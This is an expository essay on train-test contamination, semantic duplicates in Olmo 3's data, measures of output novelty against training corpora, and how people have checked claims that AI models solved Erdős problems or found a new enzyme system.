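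Overlap between training and test data can still inflate scores substantially. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a growing literature in which models do significantly worse on test items they haven't seen. It gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI reported a state-of-the-art score on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and claimed that there was no contamination, but outsiders later challenged that claim.

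Whether a question is training or test material depends on what each developer does with it, even when the benchmark labels it "test". For example, MMLU has no formal training set, so *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned models on MMLU's test questions and evaluated them on its validation questions, which is a sound split for the paper's purpose.

Recent checks for overlap go beyond matching strings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from twelve groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near copies, and an assessment of meaning. The resulting 5 million or so pairs are manageable because the training tasks are explicit and few. The same comparison for the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture would involve more than 12 trillion pairs.

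### Holding out whole types of task

A developer can separate tasks more strictly in post-training, where it chooses the tasks itself. Google did this for FLAN, a language model with 137 billion parameters that it fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets, each rewritten as instructions. Google's *Introducing FLAN* (2021) explains that leaving out a single dataset would not be enough, since training on one dataset might help with another. The team therefore grouped the datasets by type of task, and to test FLAN on one group, it trained the model on all the others. FLAN did better than the same model without instruction tuning on 21 of 25 tasks. T0, which the BigScience research collaboration released the same year, also kept whole types of task out of its instruction tuning.

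Neither team kept those types of task out of pretraining. One of FLAN's clusters is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model could have learned some of this before instruction tuning, from web pages that explain logic, correct a false inference or discuss an exam question.

The two versions of FLAN shared the same pretraining, so whatever they learned from the web affected both. The difference between them therefore shows that instruction tuning on some types of task helps with others, but it doesn't show that FLAN could do a type of task it had never encountered. People also chose how to sort the datasets into clusters, and a different sorting would have produced a different held-out set.

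### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

String matching misses semantic duplicates. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common these are in Olmo 3's training data in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same thing but has a different description and different code.

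The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 per cent of its pretraining and midtraining data. For each test item, they kept the 0.1 per cent of passages with the closest embeddings, then took up to 100 candidates from each training dataset. A language model checked whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked those the first had accepted.

At least one semantic duplicate was found for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 per cent of the problems in a set from Codeforces. None were found for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

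Spiesberger and colleagues also unexpectedly found exact copies. One of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning datasets contained at least 49.5 per cent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, and about 70 per cent or more of the puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 per cent during reinforcement learning, and they think direct training on the puzzles probably explains the rise. Outsiders could find the error only because the Olmo team publishes its data, and the team has since corrected it.

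Standard filters removed very few of the semantic duplicates:

| Method | Share removed, Codeforces | Share removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These rates may understate what the filters achieve on raw data. The Olmo team filtered its data before publishing it, so the search could find only the duplicates that remained. Still, those are the duplicates that affect a model's scores.

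The prevalence figures depend on the judge, which Spiesberger and colleagues tested against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed 30.4 per cent of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, and it wrongly marked up to 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates as duplicates. The researchers conclude that their prevalence figures are lower bounds.

They expect missed duplicates to outnumber false ones, but this is less certain for a count of problems with *at least one* duplicate, since one false match is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If the judge wrongly accepted 5.5 per cent of candidates independently, a problem with 100 candidates and no true duplicates would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.945^100) of counting as contaminated. The real error rate must be far lower, since about a quarter of the Codeforces problems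 ended up with no duplicate. The second check also removed some errors, and in the hand-labelled Codeforces sample the judge never accepted an unrelated pair. Looking only at each problem's closest match reduces the effect of false matches. That match was a duplicate for 28.4 per cent of Codeforces problems and about 90 per cent of MBPP problems. On these numbers, duplication is almost universal for simple programming exercises and common, to an uncertain degree, for competition problems.

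The 1 per cent sample, by contrast, makes duplicates easy to miss. If the pretraining data held a single duplicate of a problem, the sample would have a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even with 100 duplicates, the chance of including at least one would be only 63 per cent.

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), then tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related control benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over. They made the semantic duplicates themselves, for example by having a model write a new story around the logic of an existing murder mystery.

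| Benchmark and training data | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (most altered) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
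| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, while the control score stayed flat. Training on the non-duplicate passages whose embeddings were closest to MuSR made almost no difference, so similar subject matter doesn't explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalisation* for an improvement that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

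The researchers divided the MuSR mysteries into two halves, and the generalisation gap was small: accuracy on the unseen half was within a point of accuracy on the seen half. The model had therefore learned something general about MuSR mysteries instead of just memorising the ones it had seen. But because the same program produced both halves, the split could not show whether the model had learned detective reasoning or become familiar with the way that program constructs its stories.

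The control was supposed to settle that, but MuSR's was weak. Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent on it before any fine-tuning, and guessing would give about 24. Scores on a test that is far too hard can stay flat even if a model's reasoning improves a little. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. Only MBPP had a closely matched control, HumanEval, which is also a set of Python exercises. The semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, the clearest transfer on any of the controls. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend controls on which a model already scores well above chance.

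Many of ZebraLogic's "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Some of its heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The effect of semantic duplicates varies across benchmarks.

A real training set would contain a much smaller proportion of duplicates. To estimate a natural rate, the researchers used MBPP, where about 40 per cent of the closest 0.1 per cent of passages were duplicates. Multiplying the two gives 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned each of three base models (Olmo 3 and two Qwen models) on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher with the duplicates than without.

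For Olmo 3, the two runs were indistinguishable on these mysteries after five passes, and part of the later difference came from the clean run falling from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent. The Qwen results are steadier. But the rate comes from short programming exercises, which are common on the web. The experiment applies it to long mysteries, for which the search found no natural duplicates. It also duplicates all 125 items at once, so murder mysteries make up 5 per cent of the training set. The experiment shows that a modest amount of duplication can raise scores on unduplicated items, but not how much contamination has raised any published score.

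Spiesberger and colleagues also claim that nobody has ever tried a true hold-out for language models, meaning a strict separation of training and test sets, verified on open training data. This seems right for large general-purpose models, but it is too strong for language models in general. A researcher who trains a small model only on program-generated text can separate the two sets by construction, and filtering a corpus or cutting it off at a date can separate them partially.

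### Training on the test task

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test item or semantic duplicate if its developer has trained it on the same kind of task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add question-and-answer material to pretraining, and others choose their data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores, as the Olmo 3 team did.

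They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Larger training runs usually produce better scores, so they fitted the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c_e is the level at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same pretraining compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

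They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar material.

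Contamination could have produced the same pattern if the newer models had memorised test answers, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the question format. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they first took the model's answer to be the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the same options in the prompt and asked the model to pick one, the advantage rose to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice format from MMLU, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared there too.

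Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or forbid training on the test task, so they propose giving all models the same task-specific training before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train that way.

This makes the comparison fairer but changes what the test measures. The score now shows how well a model performs after the extra training, while somebody who uses the model as released may care more about how it performs without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that people rarely use base models without adapting them. The models in their study also predate the current generation, which developers train far more heavily on explicit tasks. The finding means that two models would still be unequally prepared for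 the same held-out test even if a search removed every duplicate.

### Where a duplicate ends and a lesson begins

Removing everything that helps with a test would defeat the purpose of training. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, even when the training item poses a harder or more general problem. A model that fully learned breadth-first search, which explores a maze outwards from the start until it reaches the goal, could solve every maze the generator can produce. Under a literal reading of the definition, one good tutorial on breadth-first search would therefore be a duplicate of every possible maze test, and any split that excluded it would test whether the model could invent the method for itself.

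*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether agents improve with experience on business tasks, faces the same tension in designing its training tasks. If these directly demonstrated the test procedure, agents might improve only by reusing a template, but if they had nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement would prove nothing because there was nothing useful to learn. For each shared business setting, the benchmark therefore spreads the underlying rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks. It specifies in advance which parts of the test rely on training and what changes between the two.

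A task generator makes it easy to enforce a boundary but doesn't determine where the boundary should be. Stooke and colleagues held out tasks by distance in XLand, their suite of three-dimensional worlds. For mazes, an evaluator could exclude every training maze that differs from a test maze by fewer than ten walls, after checking all rotations and reflections. A threshold of one wall might let the agent solve a test maze by recalling a route it had practised, while a very large threshold might leave too few training mazes to learn from. Counting walls can also mislead, because one new wall can block the only short route while twenty others leave the solution unchanged.

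The threshold is a convention, but it is useful if everyone states the one they used. An evaluator with a generator can also train agents at several thresholds and plot their scores against distance from the training mazes. A sharp fall just beyond the training mazes would suggest that the agent depends on close copies, while a flat curve would suggest that it has learned something more general. The evaluator then doesn't have to label each training item as a duplicate or a useful example. Researchers cannot easily draw such a curve for web text, because they have no agreed distance between tasks and usually can't retrain the model.

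Testing how far an improvement transfers to other tasks can partly substitute for a held-out split. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP test items also improved results on HumanEval, so the duplicates taught some programming as well. The distinction between performance within and beyond the training distribution matters when someone cites a benchmark score as evidence about tasks that nobody has trained for. But as Spiesberger and colleagues note, developers may no longer need models to go beyond the training distribution if they can bring all common tasks into it.

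### What a perfect split would leave open

Suppose a developer did achieve a clean split, with training and test text drawn independently from one distribution. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, ask what the held-out sample could then establish. Let q* be the true distribution of documents, q₁ and q₂ two models of it, and f(q, q*) a measure of how far a model is from the truth. An evaluator computes a score for each model from the sample, where lower is better. The measure f is *c-weakly evaluable* if, given enough data, the following holds with high probability:

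score(q₁) ≤ score(q₂) implies f(q₁, q*) ≤ c·f(q₂, q*) + ε

If c = 1, f is *strongly evaluable*, and we can use the sample to identify the better model to any desired precision. If c = 3, the model that scores better on the sample might be up to three times as far from the truth as the other model.

The answer depends on f. If the evaluator checks one property with a limited range, such as whether a passage contains working code, the difference between its frequency in real text and in the model's output is strongly evaluable, for the same reason that 1,000 held-out mazes give a good estimate. The largest difference over a collection of yes/no checks is also strongly evaluable if the collection is not too flexible. Technically, the collection must have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of documents that the checks can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible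 way. Aiyer and colleagues prove that, without this limit, a factor of 3 is the best possible guarantee.

Some common measures have no guarantee. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over real documents x, and it becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a document that can occur. If one document in a million is of this kind, a sample of 10,000 will contain none 99 per cent of the time, and a model with infinite divergence will look as good as a perfect one. Perplexity, the usual score for language models on held-out text, has the same weakness because it also depends on the logarithms of the model's probabilities. These are worst-case results, and Aiyer and colleagues show that perplexity can work for some purposes under extra conditions.

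The framework also takes q* as given, and for language models q* is again a distribution over documents, not tasks.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even success on a perfect split would leave important behaviour unexplained. They trained a small language model on strings such as aabb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model openings such as abaa, which break the second rule and so never occur in training. The model can still satisfy the first rule by adding bb, which makes three of each letter.

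The model kept the letters balanced in 43.7 per cent of such cases. The researchers also trained one model with extra data that encouraged this behaviour and another with data that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal error on held-out strings but behaved very differently on the impossible openings. No held-out string begins with abaa, so no test on held-out strings could have distinguished the models.

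Reizinger and colleagues prove that a version of this problem remains even when nearly every string has some chance of appearing in the data, as on the web. They start from the synthetic setting of Xie and colleagues, in which a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. By changing the probabilities of a few very rare sequences, they construct a second model that lacks this ability, although its divergence from the first is arbitrarily small. Low test error therefore doesn't guarantee the ability, but the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a model without it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the useful behaviour of real models to *inductive biases*, the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

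An evaluator might respond by adding a test from outside the training distribution. Whether one such test is enough depends on how well its result predicts the results of others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this for natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on a few dozen to 128 examples from one of two datasets. At several points during fine-tuning, they measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others.

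Accuracy on all the datasets tends to rise as a model gets better at the task, which would make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each outside score from the score on the original dataset and kept the difference:

e_d = outside score on d − score predicted from the original dataset

They then checked whether these differences were correlated for each pair of outside tests, and found no general pattern. The same two tests could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and neither larger models nor the choice of training dataset made the correlations reliably stronger. The raw scores also varied widely. After training on one of the datasets, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0 per cent on one outside test and 49.7 on another, where guessing would give 50.

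Boglioni and colleagues studied only one type of task, and current systems are much stronger than the models they tested. They could not determine whether the outside tests appeared in the models' pretraining data. Two indirect detection methods were mostly inconclusive, and searching OLMo 2's public training data was harder than they expected. Their tests are therefore out-of-distribution only relative to the small fine-tuning sets they chose.

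## Novelty measures with and without the training corpus

Evaluators build a held-out split before a test, but it is usually after a model has written a proof or solved an unfamiliar problem that people ask whether it was repeating its training data.

When a generator produces the training tasks, an evaluator may be able to establish definitively whether a test task is new to the agents. Stooke and colleagues trained agents in XLand on about 700,000 different games, none of them Capture the Flag, and then tested them on Capture the Flag. To confirm that the game was new to the agents, an evaluator needs a log of every game generated during training and a definition of Capture the Flag precise enough to search that log. If the definition matches only the exact wording of the goals, a version with the flag colours swapped would count as a different game, even if the agents had practised it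 thousands of times.

Even if Capture the Flag is absent from the log, one of the 700,000 games in the log might differ from it by a single condition, so the agents may have had little left to work out. The evaluator therefore also needs a measure of distance between games. Stooke and colleagues could define one because XLand builds every goal from a fixed set of parts.

For an open-data language model, the published corpus can serve as the log. But it contains texts rather than games, so researchers have mostly measured the novelty of the text a model writes. To do this, they have had to choose what to search for and how to measure distance.

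### Counting unseen phrases

The simplest measure looks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. The lexical novelty of an output y is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the corpus:

novelty_n(y) = n-grams in y that are absent from the corpus / all n-grams in y

Davydov and colleagues credit McCoy and colleagues with introducing this measure in 2023, in work known as RAVEN. Merrill and colleagues followed in 2024 with a tool called Rusty-DAWG and also examined how likely a model is to produce n-grams from its training data.

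Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "keep one hand on the wall and you will find the exit", and a model writes "place your palm against the hedge and eventually you will get out". None of the ten three-word sequences in the model's sentence is in the corpus, so its novelty is 100 per cent, although the advice is the same. If the model instead writes "keep one hand on the wall and you will never find the exit", eight of the eleven sequences are in the corpus, so its novelty is 27 per cent, although the meaning is reversed.

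A real corpus would contain many of the paraphrase's three-word sequences, such as "you will get", in unrelated texts. Longer sequences avoid these chance matches, but then nearly everything looks new. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, while a corpus of 6 trillion words can contain at most 6 × 10¹². Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but ordinary sentences also become unique after a few words. A high novelty score for long sequences therefore means little without a score for human text to compare it with.

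Scanning trillions of words for each n-gram would take far too long, so the tools build an index first. A suffix array, one standard kind, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a search that halves the list at each step can find them in about 43 steps in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. Infini-gram makes such searches practical for trillion-token corpora, and OLMoTrace uses them to link passages in an Olmo model's answer to training documents that contain the same words.

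A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have written them anyway. To find out whether a document influenced an answer, researchers have to estimate how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on that document. Davydov and colleagues know of only one study that has made these estimates for an entire pretraining corpus, because the methods require so much computation. Phrase searches require little enough to run on the largest corpora, but they can't support causal claims.

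### Measuring distance in meaning

Davydov and colleagues wanted a measure that recognises paraphrases. They define semantic novelty as the distance between the output's embedding and the nearest embedding in the corpus:

semantic novelty(y) = min_{d∈C} [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here C is the corpus and φ converts a text into its embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The advice about the hedge should now be close to the original sentence. The sentence containing "never" probably would be too, since embeddings often capture a text's subject better than its claim.

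Davydov and colleagues cut the training corpora of the SmolLM and SmolLM2 models into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and computed an embedding for each chunk. For every output, they then retrieved the 100 chunks with the closest embeddings.

The second stage uses a slower, more precise model that compares texts token by token. The researchers split each output and its 100 chunks into fragments of a fixed length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and record the best match for each fragment. As the fragments get longer, the matches shift from reused phrases to reused passages.

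The third stage calibrates the scores against human writing:

calibrated similarity = raw similarity of a fragment / median raw similarity of human fragments

The human fragments have the same length as the model's and come from the same kind of text. A calibrated score of 1 means the model's text is about as close to the corpus as comparable human text. A score above 1 means the model's text is closer, and so less novel.

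This adjustment is needed because raw scores vary with length and subject, even for human text kept out of the corpus. Suppose a model's fragment has a raw similarity of 0.6. If it is a forum post, and human forum posts typically score 0.5, its calibrated score is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so it is less novel than a typical human post. If it is a solution to a school mathematics problem, for which human answers typically score 0.75, its calibrated score is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, so it is more novel than a typical human answer.

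With a maze generator, an evaluator could build this scale directly by generating 1,000 fresh mazes, measuring how far each lies from its nearest training maze, and seeing where the maze in question falls among them. Nobody can rerun the process that produced the web, so held-out human writing has to take the place of fresh samples. It is a good substitute only if it resembles the model's output and is absent from the corpus.

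For open-ended writing, the researchers used 1,210 documents from the Reddit and academic sections of Dolma, a public dataset that SmolLM's developers did not train on. However, SmolLM's web data could still contain some of the same forum threads or papers. Any such copies would raise the human scores and make the models look more novel than they are.

The choice of human text can also change the results. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, lists several approved answers to each. When Davydov and colleagues calibrated against a different approved answer, the order of the two instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models reversed, though the main conclusions held.

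The method needs little compute once the index exists. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU hours in total, mostly to embed the corpus, and the resulting files take up about 20 terabytes. Analysing all the TruthfulQA answers then took an hour and a half on a GPU, plus some CPU time. But Olmo 3's corpus is far larger than SmolLM's, so it would need a larger index.

### New answers and wrong answers

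Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, each with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. When given the first 1,000 tokens of a human-written document, SmolLM models produced continuations about as novel as the human ones. SmolLM2's continuations were slightly less novel.

Both model families produced text closer to the corpus when they had no document to continue, and longer fragments were generally more novel than short ones. The researchers conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer passages than phrase counts had suggested.

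New ideas and nonsense both score as novel on this measure, because both are far from everything in the corpus. Davydov and colleagues therefore counted only correct answers on their benchmarks. Among these, answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems were relatively close to the corpus, while answers to TruthfulQA and rewrites of existing texts were more novel. The difference is probably due to the tasks, because there are few ways to set out a short calculation.

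The filter also complicates comparisons between models. The researchers report that the smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than the larger ones, which would fit with larger models memorising more. But the smaller base model had 40 correct GSM8K answers, compared with 394 for the larger one. The two medians therefore come from different sets of questions, and the smaller model's 40 were probably among the easiest.

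The filter also seems to have let errors through. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. The base version of the larger SmolLM2 answered that swallowing gum is not harmful. This answer had a calibrated similarity of 4.88, meaning it was much closer to the corpus than the reference answer was. The instruction-tuned version's answer, that gum can cause a blockage, scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues treat both answers as correct and suggest that instruction tuning may explain the extra detail in the second. But the second answer is hard to reconcile with the reference, so its high novelty could partly reflect error.

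This example illustrates the study's finding that instruction tuning makes correct answers score as more novel. However, the index contains only the pretraining corpus. When asked how many people were in its family, the instruction-tuned model replied that it was an AI and had no personal experiences, and this reply scored 0.52. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning explicitly teaches such replies. The model could have copied this one from its fine-tuning data, and the measure would still count it as novel. The result therefore shows that instruction tuning moves answers away from the pretraining corpus, but not that the answers are new to the model.

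Individual scores are also noisy. Two SmolLM2 models solved a problem about a car in the slow lane with the same two calculations and nearly the same words, but one answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. The researchers recommend the measure for comparing large sets of outputs, not for judging single texts.

To check the scores against human judgement, a person read 149 pairs of TruthfulQA answers without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the more novel or creative answer in each pair. These choices agreed with the scores 83 per cent of the time. But the reader couldn't know what was in the corpus, and may have found the instruction-tuned answers more creative partly because they were longer and more detailed. The agreement is some evidence that the measure tracks what looks original, but not that it tracks what the model had to work out for itself.

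### Novelty relative to experience

François Chollet proposed a measure of what a system must work out beyond its training in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He calls it generalisation difficulty. In simplified notation, for a task T and a training curriculum C, it is

GD = H(S_T | S_C) / H(S_T)

S_T is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill on the test task, and S_C is the shortest program that performs optimally on everything in the curriculum. H(S_T) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S_T, and H(S_T | S_C) is that length when the program is given S_C. The ratio H(S_T | S_C) / H(S_T) is close to 0 if S_C already contains S_T, and close to 1 if S_C doesn't help produce S_T.

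Suppose the shortest program that finds the shortest route through any maze takes 1,000 bits. An agent trains only on loop-free mazes, which have just one route, so a simple search can return the first route it finds. If converting this search into one that works on all mazes takes another 300 bits, mazes with loops have a generalisation difficulty of 0.3 for this agent. For an agent that has already trained on mazes with loops, the difficulty is roughly 0. The test mazes are the same in both cases, so the test alone cannot determine generalisation difficulty.

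No program can calculate H in general, so an evaluator could only estimate generalisation difficulty even with a complete training log. If the curriculum is unknown, S_C is unknown too, and the evaluator can't make that estimate. Publishing a web corpus wouldn't be enough to determine S_C, because web text has no standard of success that defines optimal performance.

Chollet also gives a version that accounts for the system's state before training, so that built-in knowledge doesn't count as learning. An evaluator could treat a finished pretrained model as this initial state and ignore how it was trained. But any task the model can already do would have a difficulty close to 0, because a short instruction to run the model would produce the solution. The result would be the same whether the model had memorised the solution or discovered it.

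### Erdős problems and the published record

When a developer keeps its training corpus secret, outsiders can instead search the published literature to check whether anyone reported the same result before the model produced it.

Mathematics offers the clearest cases, because experts or software can check a proof without knowing where it came from. Many recent claims concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website in 2023. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

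That month, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil later deleted the post. According to The Decoder, "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

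*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that the same ten results were previously published solutions that the model located. It adds that the problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources, so it can be very hard to tell whether a problem is open or was solved decades ago. That difficulty made the model's search useful, but the search was not evidence that GPT-5 could produce new proofs.

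A more difficult case followed in December, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 to write a proof for Problem 333. Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning, claiming that a language model had for the first time solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto said it was the second time he had made this mistake.

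In early January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, produced a version of the proof that a computer could check. A forum user known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this but states that an earlier solution could still exist, since nobody can prove there isn't one.

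Checking a proof doesn't show whether it is new, because an old proof would pass the same check. The case for novelty depends entirely on how well people searched for earlier work. That case is stronger for Problem 728 than it was for Problem 333 on Christmas morning, because someone with a good record of finding earlier work had looked for it.

The same month, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to work through 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and reported results on 13 of them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) and Quanta Magazine count four of these as new solutions and nine as old ones that the system found in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. A problem moves from the first group to the second if someone finds an earlier paper that solves it.

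*From Solvers to Research* also summarises a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems. By one of its two counts, 57 entries involved little human help and had no known comparable work in the literature. For another 24, people found comparable work afterwards. So about 30 per cent of the 81 entries with no comparable work known at first turned out to have some.

The register can't show how many of the 57 have precedents that nobody has found. If searches find 80 per cent of existing precedents, the 24 found imply a total of 30, and about 6 of the 57 would have an undiscovered precedent. If searches find only half, about 24 of the 57 would have one. Nobody knows the true success rate, and it surely varies with how obscure the problem is.

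For a similar reason, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted mathematics papers, presents its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of open problems that AI has solved.

Famous problems give better evidence of novelty, because an earlier solution would be much harder to overlook. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture dated from 1946 and mathematicians generally believed it was true, so an earlier published counterexample would almost certainly have become well known.

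The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) improves on individual announcements in another way. Its developers chose 68 open problems in advance, allowed $300 per problem and required formal verification of every solution. Since the list was fixed, nobody could report only the successes, and anyone could search for earlier solutions before a model produced one. The paper concludes that a current AI system can solve interesting open problems autonomously. This conclusion seems well supported if the problems really were open, which again depends on whether the literature already contained solutions.

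### New to the world and new to the model

A literature search tests whether a result is new to the world, not whether it is new to the model. The 1977 paper refuted the claim that Problem 333 was unsolved, but it didn't show that GPT-5.2 had copied the proof. The paper may not have been in the training data, or the model may have seen it and retained nothing useful. If the model found the proof independently, it generalised as well as it would have on an unsolved problem.

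Conversely, the training data can contain a result that the literature doesn't. Developers train on sources that a search of journals doesn't cover, such as forum posts, code and material they have commissioned. So even if a search finds nothing, the result may exist in published work that the searchers missed or in unpublished work that they could not have found.

Even a result that appears nowhere else may be close to the training data. For example, a new proof could apply a familiar argument to slightly different numbers. For the unit distance result, experts informally assessed this distance. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. This is good evidence that the proof is far from known approaches, but weaker evidence that it is far from the training data,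 which presumably included plenty of algebraic number theory and perhaps similar combinations of fields elsewhere.

### The enzyme dispute

A dispute over a biological discovery centred on unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's Claude model had autonomously found a new enzyme system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has a regular series of repeated DNA sequences similar to the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

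Anthropic had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, undescribed reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy noticed the repeats beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria, then searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions.

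Anthropic's claim of novelty was narrower than its headline. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise other features of the system, including the repeats and an additional protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the work had not been peer reviewed.

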